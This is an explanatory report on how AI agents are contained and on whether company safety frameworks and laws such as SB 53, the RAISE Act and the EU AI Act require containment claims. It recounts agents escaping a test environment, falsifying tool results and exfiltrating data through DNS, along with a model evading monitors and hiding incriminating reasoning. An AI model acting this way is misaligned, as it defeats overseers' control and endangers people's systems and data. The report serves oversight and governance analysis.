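Evidence about behaviour is still necessary, because containment doesn't cover harm that agents do with access they are meant to have. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) explains that agents often need outside tools and data, and can take unintended actions with them without breaking out of anything. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send the wrong email from inside a perfect sandbox. Sabin describes a new test, ScopeBench, that measures whether agents on hacking assignments keep to the rules even when breaking them would help. ScopeBench is closer to BugFleet's work than most behaviour tests are, but it doesn't measure what happens when an agent breaks the rules either. Sabin also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants systems with "limits we can test", which a behaviour rate can't provide because it isn't a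 limit.

### How a safety case fits the evidence together

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers start writing it when development begins and update it until the system goes out of service.

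A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument. The claim is what the company wants the reader to believe, and the evidence is the tests and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the bridge between the two. The argument is the part companies most often leave out. If a company writes "Our agents are contained, and here is our penetration test," it has given a claim and some evidence, but without an argument, a reader can't tell whether the test covered the claim.

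Here is a small case for the invented BugFleet claim that no agent can send data to the internet during a job. The argument is that an agent can send data out only through a network connection, and that each machine has only two, neither of which leads to the internet. The grades are what Singh and colleagues' scale might give.

| What must be true | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine can reach only the coordinator and the library server | Live settings checked and forbidden connections tried at the start of every job | Strong |
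| Neither server relays traffic to the internet | A design document | Moderate |
| Agents can't bypass the network settings by breaking the virtual machine | An outside attack test with last year's model | Weak |

Laying the case out this way shows the last row, which the original claim didn't mention. The argument depends on the virtual machine, but the virtual machine's test is out of date.

Singh and colleagues combine the grades with a weakest-link rule. If e(d) is the grade for each thing that must be true, the grade for the whole claim is the lowest of them:

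L = min e(d)

BugFleet's claim is therefore weak, and more start-up checks wouldn't improve it, because that row is already strong. A new attack test with the current model would raise the claim to moderate, where it would stay until someone tested the servers. The rule only limits how high the grade can be. Singh and colleagues say that it gives no probability of safety, and that even a full set of strong grades doesn't prove that the parts work together. The rule also depends on the company listing every item honestly, since it could raise its grade by leaving out the last row. They say that nobody may drop an item because its grade is inconvenient, but an outsider has to enforce that.

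They apply the rule to a case much like a product launch. An agent does well on a benchmark that gives it simulated tools and accounts, and someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The test is well documented and other researchers can repeat it, but nobody has shown that anything limits what the agent can do with a real account. The evidence of containment is therefore absent, so the conclusion is also graded absent, and a higher benchmark score would not change that grade.

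Some safety cases rest on the claim that the system isn't capable of the harm in question. A company that advertises a 90% score on CyberGym can hardly argue that its agents lack the skill to exploit a flaw, so its safety case has to rest on the limits placed around them.

The evidence needed depends mostly on what an agent could do if the claim were false. If BugFleet's agents hold only a copy of open-source code and a key that expires within the hour, the main danger is that they attack other people's systems. Start-up checks, a recent outside attack test and a tested shutdown would reasonably justify using them. If the same agents hold an administrator password for several hospitals' scans, no realistic number of clean runs would be enough, and BugFleet should remove the password before planning more tests.

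## How to check whether a company's safety framework requires the claim

BugFleet's customers can ask for a containment claim and the evidence behind it, but the company can refuse. It would have less choice if its own safety framework required the claim. Several large AI companies have safety frameworks. These documents are long, and words like "security" and "safeguards" can refer to several things, so it helps to read them with specific questions in mind.

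### Questions to put to a framework

1. What triggers a duty? It could be a capability threshold, a release to customers or use inside the company. A duty that begins at release doesn't cover the tests that come before it.
2. How much harm does the framework deal with? A policy on catastrophes may not apply to a stolen database.
3. Which danger is the duty meant to prevent? Protection against theft keeps outsiders away from the model, and misuse safeguards deal with customers. Neither limits what the company's own agents can reach.
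4. What evidence does the company have to produce?
5. Who reviews the evidence, and who makes the decision?
6. Does the company have to publish the evidence?
7. What happens if the evidence is missing?

In a safety framework, "we will" and "we require" are commitments, while "we may", "we expect" and "potential" leave the company free to do something else.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, is the latest on record. It tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the High level in cyber if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can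 plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

| Question | OpenAI's answer in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At High, external release or large-scale internal use; at Critical, development itself |
| Size of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Danger | Theft of the model, misuse, and harmful actions by the model itself |
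| Evidence | A Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains |
| Review | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees |
| Publication | Information about safeguards for major releases above High, which OpenAI may redact or summarise |
| Missing evidence | The advisory group can ask for more tests or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release |

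OpenAI addresses containment under harmful actions by the model. It lists five "potential claims" that could show that a misaligned model, one that doesn't behave as its developer intended, won't cause severe harm. The containment claim, "System Architecture", is that the system's design and "restricted permissions" prevent the model from doing the harm. The other four are that the model can't act on its own, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, and that people and other AI systems oversee it reliably.

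OpenAI's framework allows for a containment claim but doesn't require one, since OpenAI could rely on the model's good values instead. OpenAI also warns that its examples of safeguards "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, welcomes the attention to misalignment but objects that OpenAI doesn't state how sure it has to be that a safeguard works. It argues that without this the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is strong for containment, because a design document and a month of attacks by outside testers could both count as evidence that containment works.

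The trigger also leaves out most customers. For a model at the High level in cyber, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards before external release, but requires misalignment safeguards only for large-scale internal use. A separate table partly fills this gap by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a "potential response" for any model at High or above, in case the model can carry out long attacks without human direction.

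The framework also sets a very high bar for harm. If BugFleet's agents copied the scans of several hospitals to a stranger's server, thousands of patients would have reason to be angry, but the theft would fall far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm. OpenAI writes that its safety measures also address many smaller harms, but it doesn't promise to prevent them in the framework.

The Hugging Face intrusion, which involved an unreleased prototype in a test, shows what can happen before the trigger. The number of agents arguably made that test a large-scale internal use, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,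 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring wasn't running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Duties that depend on capability generally have this weakness, because a company that underestimates its model may not apply the safeguards until after the model has shown that they were needed.

The framework also makes tests more dangerous. OpenAI requires evaluators to measure the model's full ability, with the best available harness and almost no refusals. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous skill, but the evaluation instructions don't limit what the test agents can reach.

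### From Astra's cyber scores to its safeguards

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, so it is a good case for following a threshold from start to finish. The process began with internal tests in early August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, based on more than its perfect score on ExploitBench. On a version of the benchmark rebuilt with newer flaws, OpenAI saw Astra find and use two previously unknown ones. When experts assessed it against well-defended software, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to get full control. The browser escape is more informative than the perfect score for anyone designing containment.

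The next step would be to look up the safeguards for a Critical model, but version 2 doesn't list any. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. It doesn't mention such an update in its announcements about Astra, which use the 2025 definition of Critical.

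OpenAI set out the safeguards in blog posts instead. The 7 August post lists isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and sandboxed execution. OpenAI also paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August it added that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service couldn't open a route to the internet by itself, which directly addresses the flaw in its package service. The safeguards therefore included containment, but for OpenAI's own research.

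The safeguards for customers are different, and OpenAI's post of 1 September names two dangers they must address, malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. To counter unauthorised actions, OpenAI relies on training and on monitors that stop suspicious activity. It writes that these safeguards must "rapidly detect and contain" such actions, but "contain" here means stopping an action after it has begun, not setting a limit that prevents it.

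OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in the Hugging Face case. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and put tempting targets in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is an impressive improvement in behaviour, but the test doesn't show what would have stopped Astra if it had gone for them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers asked it to during certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these were adversarial tests and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall. Even so, the results are a good reason to want a fixed limit behind the monitors. Codex's default sandbox provides one, but customers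 who connect Astra to their own software have only the limits they build themselves.

OpenAI had a rule to halt development, but it paused only some training and later continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI could fairly argue that the rule no longer applied because it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. An outsider can't check this, because the framework contained no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

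### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was clearer about missing evidence. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the policy matched levels of capability with required protections, called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

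Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped its unilateral promise to pause in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. The latest version on record, after several changes, is 3.4, effective 8 July. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a Frontier Safety Roadmap, rules for regular Risk Reports, and governance. An appendix now contains notes on the AI Safety Levels, which were once the core of the policy.

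The roadmap consists of goals. One of them, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its filters that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, and it finished in October, almost three months early. The goal was specific, and Anthropic deserves credit for meeting it. But its wording doesn't make any release depend on success, and the archive is also for goals that Anthropic has "meaningfully modified". The goal also concerned safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, not containment.

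The Risk Reports are more useful to someone looking for a containment claim. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is structured like a safety case, with numbered claims and an argument for each. It has sections on sandboxing in training and evaluations, sandboxing in internal deployments, and important limitations. The policy also has rules for how Anthropic chooses outside reviewers, what access they get, and what Anthropic may redact. A framework that regularly produces a public document about sandboxes is a real improvement on one that only allows for a containment claim.

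However, those sections are in an appendix on monitoring internal use. In the same report, Anthropic argues that external use is less likely than internal use to cause catastrophic harm, at least through the kinds of misalignment it considers there. That may well be right for catastrophes, because staff can give agents access to the company's own code and models. But it doesn't help a customer who wants to know what a bug-finding agent can reach on a hospital's network.

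Anthropic can still pause without the old promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a promised one, but under the old policy outsiders could say in advance when the company had to stop, and could accuse it of breaking its word if it didn't.

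### Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, also starts from capability levels and aims to address severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities" of frontier models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, reports that the new version requires stronger security where the risk is misuse, including measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. That standard builds on a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting models from theft. A company could meet it and still run agents with open internet access, because protecting a model from theft does not limit what its agents can reach.

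The revision also merged the framework's treatment of misalignment with that of AI systems that do AI research. A reader should look for limits on agents in this merged part. The review concludes that the framework improved but still relies on Google's internal judgement, with "limited external accountability". Google DeepMind promises on its page about the framework, *Frontier safety*, to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate". Google also relied on its own judgement when it decided not to disclose the Gemini break-ins.

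xAI's framework covers two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, in the version that xAI (2025) published on 31 December. "Loss of control" sounds close to containment. But in the version of 30 June, xAI (2026) explains that its evaluation and mitigation strategy focuses on "individual model behaviors". It sorts these into how easily people can abuse the model, what bad tendencies it has (such as deceiving users), and which dangerous skills it has. An agent's network access isn't a behaviour of the model, so it falls outside all three groups.

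Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) identifies highly capable models and avoids imposing requirements on less capable ones, which fall under the company's general AI governance programme. Microsoft also sells a bug-finding system that uses a fleet of agents. If none of the models in that system counted as highly capable, the framework might not apply to it, however well the agents could attack software together.

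| Framework and latest version on record | Starting point | Who reviews | Where to look for limits on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Capability thresholds | Internal group, leaders and a board committee; outsiders if OpenAI sees a need | "System Architecture", one of five possible claims about a misaligned model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Risk Reports and roadmap goals | Internal governance, plus rules for outside review | Sandboxing sections of the Risk Reports |
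| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Capability levels | Mostly internal | The part on misalignment and AI research |
| xAI, 30 June 2026 | Model behaviours | Not compared here | Loss of control |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Highly capable models | Not compared here | Security of key assets |

All five versions predate Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July, and no later amendment has come to light. OpenAI came closest to amending its framework on 18 August, when it announced that it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin reports that the company considered the framework, most of which dates from 2023, a poor fit for the systems it now builds. Anthropic plans a separate policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework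 by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). For now, a reader who wants to know what the companies learned from the summer's incidents has to look in their blog posts and technical reports.

OpenAI has two frameworks with similar names and purposes, and someone who checked only the better-known Preparedness Framework would miss two parts of the other. OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. It has a risk tier for loss of control, which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as its own category, and a section on identifying and reporting critical safety incidents.

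### Are the details in the engineering documents?

Companies could object that a safety framework is the wrong place to look for containment details. A framework sets thresholds and establishes who is in charge, and it has to last for a year or more. Firewall settings can change every week, so they belong in engineering documents. On this view, a framework shouldn't be faulted for not describing a sandbox.

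Much of this defence is correct. OpenAI describes the sandbox in its Codex documentation, and Anthropic has published an engineering article on containment. The best recent example is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it describes three layers around research models: a sandbox that restricts permissions, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these layers. A central "Control Room" can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the Control Room itself fails.

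These claims can be checked, and OpenAI has also published a related failure. On 20 September, an agent working on a search task sent a question to an external chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

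Readers need more than the 35-second figure because a fast switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to use it. In this case, nearly all the delay came after a person had started looking at the alert. Either the alert wasn't severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, or the staff missed the deadline.

The details exist, and some are very good, but the defence is weaker on three other points. Most of the new detail is about research. 日本時事新聞 summarises OpenAI's approach as isolation and monitoring for research models, but alignment, classifiers and later investigation for models released to customers. Employees already use unreleased models outside the isolated environment, where the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. The agents with the widest access therefore have the least containment.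 This may be unavoidable if they are to do useful work, but it means a claim about research sandboxes doesn't apply to them.

OpenAI's framework had allowed for a "System Architecture" claim since April 2025, but the company published this account of its research sandboxes only after agents had escaped from one. The framework also doesn't require OpenAI to keep the account up to date. If the company removed one of the three layers next year, it would at most have to revise a web page, and it wouldn't need approval for an exception to the framework.

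A framework could solve this by requiring a current containment claim for each environment where a model above a threshold runs, and by naming the person who must approve any weakening of the claim. It wouldn't need to list any settings, so engineers could still change the firewall every week.

OpenAI is going further on outside review than its framework requires. Under version 2, OpenAI commits to outside tests of safeguards only if it decides that they are warranted and good testers are available. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest and publication. Customers should check whether any of these groups is assigned to test the sandbox.

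### Companies that coordinate other firms' models

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, and Sakana AI isn't one of them. The list dates from 2025, before Sakana AI launched Fugu, so the company may have adopted a framework since. None has turned up in its launch posts, policies or documentation. Customers of Fugu-Cyber would therefore have to rely on the frameworks of the companies whose models it uses, but Sakana AI keeps its choice of models secret.

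If one of the models were Astra, some of OpenAI's safeguards would come with it. Astra would still refuse to carry out many attacks, and OpenAI monitors all external use of the model with tools. If the monitor suspected an unauthorised action in a task requested through the API, the task would stop. A coordinator's customers would benefit from these safeguards even if they didn't know about OpenAI's framework.

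But OpenAI would see only the requests to its own model. One agent could use Astra to find a flaw, another could use a Chinese model to write the attack, and a third could run it on the customer's laptop. Each request might look harmless to the company that received it. If some agents used open-weight models on the coordinator's computers, the developers of those models wouldn't see any requests.

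The thresholds have the same gap. OpenAI tests its models with the best harness it can find, and its framework covers agent systems that substantially extend the frontier of capability, but these rules apply only to what OpenAI itself deploys. Nobody has to test whether five models from four companies, none of them Critical alone, would be Critical together. The possibility isn't far-fetched, since TrendAI got its high CyberGym score by combining several providers' models, although CyberGym doesn't measure Critical capability. Only the company that combines the models can test the whole system.

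It is also the company best placed to describe how the team works and what its own servers can reach. In the scan company's case, three parties could be involved: a model supplier whose framework covers catastrophes, a coordinator with no known framework, and a customer who runs the tools on a laptop. Each could follow its own rules without anyone having promised to limit the agents.

OpenAI seems to accept that model suppliers can't close this gap by themselves. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of OpenAI policy proposals, asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to "secure the systems they control". Under this proposal, a coordinator such as Sakana AI would be a deployer and would have to secure the systems it controls, whatever its suppliers had promised.

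## How to check whether a law or official code requires the claim

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on safety frameworks or risk assessments for developers of the largest models. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how its deployed agents are contained. The two state laws require a description of how the developer manages risk. The EU's code of practice lists sandboxes among its security measures, but developers give the details to a regulator.

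### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

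A large developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment and incident response. Containment of agents isn't one of the ten. The closest subject is the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight, which a developer could cover by describing its sandboxes or just its monitoring.

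Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at launch. Most of the contents are basic, such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outsiders took part, and other steps it took under its framework. A system card with this information is enough. The summary should mention a sandbox test if the framework includes one, but the law doesn't require the test itself.

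The definition of catastrophic risk greatly narrows these duties. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that evades its developer's control can count only if the harm could reach that scale, which the theft of several hospitals' scans probably wouldn't.

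The law requires a launch report only for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer that puts an unchanged model in a new harness and sells a hundred copies of it as a bug-finding fleet can therefore argue that it doesn't need a new report. Giving a model to a tester such as Irregular doesn't trigger a report either, because the law doesn't count access mainly for evaluation as deployment.

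SB 53 gives more force to promises a company has already made. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty, and one that materially changes it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI put its three layers of research containment into its framework and later removed one, it would probably have to explain why publicly.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries and all incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so even if one described the developer's internal sandboxes, a customer couldn't use that law to get the description.

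### What New York adds

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model and catastrophic risk as SB 53 does. The two laws also require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

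The wording differs in one place. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's regulator could use that wording to reject a framework that has only one vague sentence on internal use, but the wording doesn't make containment one of the subjects.

Large developers also have to register. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A registration identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but the law doesn't specify that it include any product safety information. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

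The power to make rules is the provision most likely to lead to containment claims. New York's new AI office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could arguably use this power to require a containment statement from the developers it covers, without waiting for another law. Hochul has also said that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A kill switch requirement would cover only stopping agents, which is one part of a containment claim.

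### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

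The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control and cyber offence. They give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, a Model Report covering the risks and mitigations. The assessment has to consider a model's access to tools and the level of human oversight, so a good report on an agent would discuss what the agent can reach.

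The chapter also comes closer than either state law to requiring containment. Its security measures include sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and isolated code execution, to guard against a model that tries to copy itself out or commit sabotage. A signatory can use another measure that achieves the same aim. These measures are mainly meant to protect the model, not to limit what a customer's agents can reach.

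The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive details, and the summary of a Model Report describes mitigations at a high level. A developer that relies on containment to control a systemic risk therefore has to explain the containment to the regulator, but doesn't have to give customers a claim they could check.

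The Act and the Code are weaker on internal use. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and its introductory text excludes some models that a provider uses only for internal processes. Under the Code, signatories should consider risks throughout a model's development, which helps with models headed for release. A research prototype that the company does not intend to sell, like the main one in the Hugging Face intrusion, may fall outside both.

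| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Model duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cyber breach |
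| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Public containment claim | Not required | Not required, though the regulator could add it | Not required; mitigations go to the regulator |

Only large developers face penalties for breaking the state laws' main duties. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

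### Models below the compute threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A customer therefore can't assume that a leading model is a "frontier model" in the legal sense.

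Both state laws count the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. A new model that takes 9 × 10^25 in all isn't covered, however well it performs. Neither law covers a model because of its cyber skill, the number of users or the number of agents.

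They also count only computing power used for training, so a better harness or a larger fleet doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold. They don't mention computing power spent on a larger model that generated training data for a smaller one. The European Commission's guidance does count computing power used to produce such data.

The state laws would still apply to Anthropic, since one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But they require launch reports and incident reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic wouldn't have to produce either for a smaller Claude. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Its whistleblower protections, however, cover employees who report a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models.

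The EU would presume that the model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, because that is nine times the threshold of 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of business users. These criteria suit agents much better than a count of training operations does.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. The recommendation goes to the legislature, so it won't change the threshold by itself.

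### Companies that coordinate other firms' models

A company like Sakana AI can sell a powerful fleet without training a large model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is one that has itself used, or intends to use, the necessary computing power to train a model. Paying for access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models doesn't count.

The answer is less clear if a coordinator fine-tunes an open-weight model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The counting rule includes the original run, which suggests that the fine-tuned model is a frontier model. But the definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and the coordinator used only the small amount for fine-tuning. Counting only the coordinator's own computing power seems the better reading, because otherwise a startup could become a frontier developer by doing a little fine-tuning.

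The coordinator's suppliers still have duties. When OpenAI makes a new frontier model available for others to combine with their software, it has to publish a transparency report about the model. The report doesn't have to describe the coordinator's harness or servers.

The EU AI Act regulates models separately from the systems built from them. A coordinator that only combines other firms' models usually provides a system, so it doesn't take on the duties of a model provider. Its suppliers must give it documentation on their models' capabilities and limits. If the coordinator modifies a model, it generally becomes a model provider under the Commission's guidance only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It could have other duties if its system falls into a high-risk category, but selling a fleet of bug-finding agents doesn't by itself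 make the system high-risk.

### False assurances and omissions

Advertising law has no compute threshold, so it applies to coordinators and small companies too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it.

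BugFleet would be taking a risk if it wrote "our agents cannot reach the internet" without checking the firewall, even if nothing went wrong. If the agents could get online, the statement would be false, and the FTC wouldn't have to prove that BugFleet meant to deceive anyone. A half-truth can also be deceptive, for example if BugFleet advertised a separate virtual machine for each agent but left out that all the machines share an administrator password.

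An omission is harder to challenge than a false claim. If BugFleet publishes a CyberGym score without mentioning the network, it usually hasn't deceived anyone, unless the advertisement as a whole leads reasonable buyers to assume a limit that doesn't exist. The FTC can still treat poor security, such as a weak sandbox, as an unfair practice if it causes substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. However, this doesn't create a general duty to describe a good sandbox.

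The FTC's case against the web-hosting company GoDaddy is a useful precedent. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that GoDaddy had misled customers about its security while failing to separate its shared hosting from less secure environments or adequately monitor security events. These are containment failures, though the case did not involve AI. GoDaddy settled, and the order bars it from misrepresenting its security and requires regular outside assessments.

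The law on statements to investors makes a similar distinction. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits untrue statements of material facts and omissions that make other statements misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court decided that a pure omission doesn't violate the part of the rule on misleading statements. A company that tells investors its agents are isolated, while hiding a serious escape, is therefore at greater legal risk than one that has never mentioned isolation. The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public, because it can be liable for leaving required facts out of its registration statement. So a prospectus may contain warnings about agents that a launch post leaves out.

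SB 53 and the RAISE Act each ban materially false or misleading statements, except reasonable ones made in good faith. These bans cover what a frontier developer says about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk and, if it is a large developer, whether it follows its framework. They probably don't cover an ordinary containment claim about a customer's files.

### Investigations after the July incidents

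The Hugging Face intrusion shows how high California's reporting threshold is under SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that agents took full control of at least one production server, but that California said the hack didn't meet the threshold.

Under the law, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and harm from an autonomous cyberattack counts only if it reaches the catastrophic scale. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some tool results, and ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so one could argue that part of this definition was met. It would be much harder to show that catastrophic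 risk materially increased.

The EU Code would have been a better fit, because it requires signatories to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Whether it applied would depend partly on whether a model on the EU market was involved. Outsiders may never learn of such a report, because signatories send it to regulators and don't have to publish it. California's first annual summary of incidents, due from 2027, will be anonymised.

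Investigators have used older laws instead. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened an investigation in September and then served its own subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Duball also mentions press reports of an FTC probe into OpenAI and other developers.

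California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it had strong safeguards while it tested dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed. The lawsuit is close to a case about a false containment claim, and it doesn't depend on the incident reaching SB 53's threshold.

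The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. If that is right, a subpoena and a lawsuit revealed a number that no launch post or mandatory public report contained. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has. No court has ruled on the allegations.

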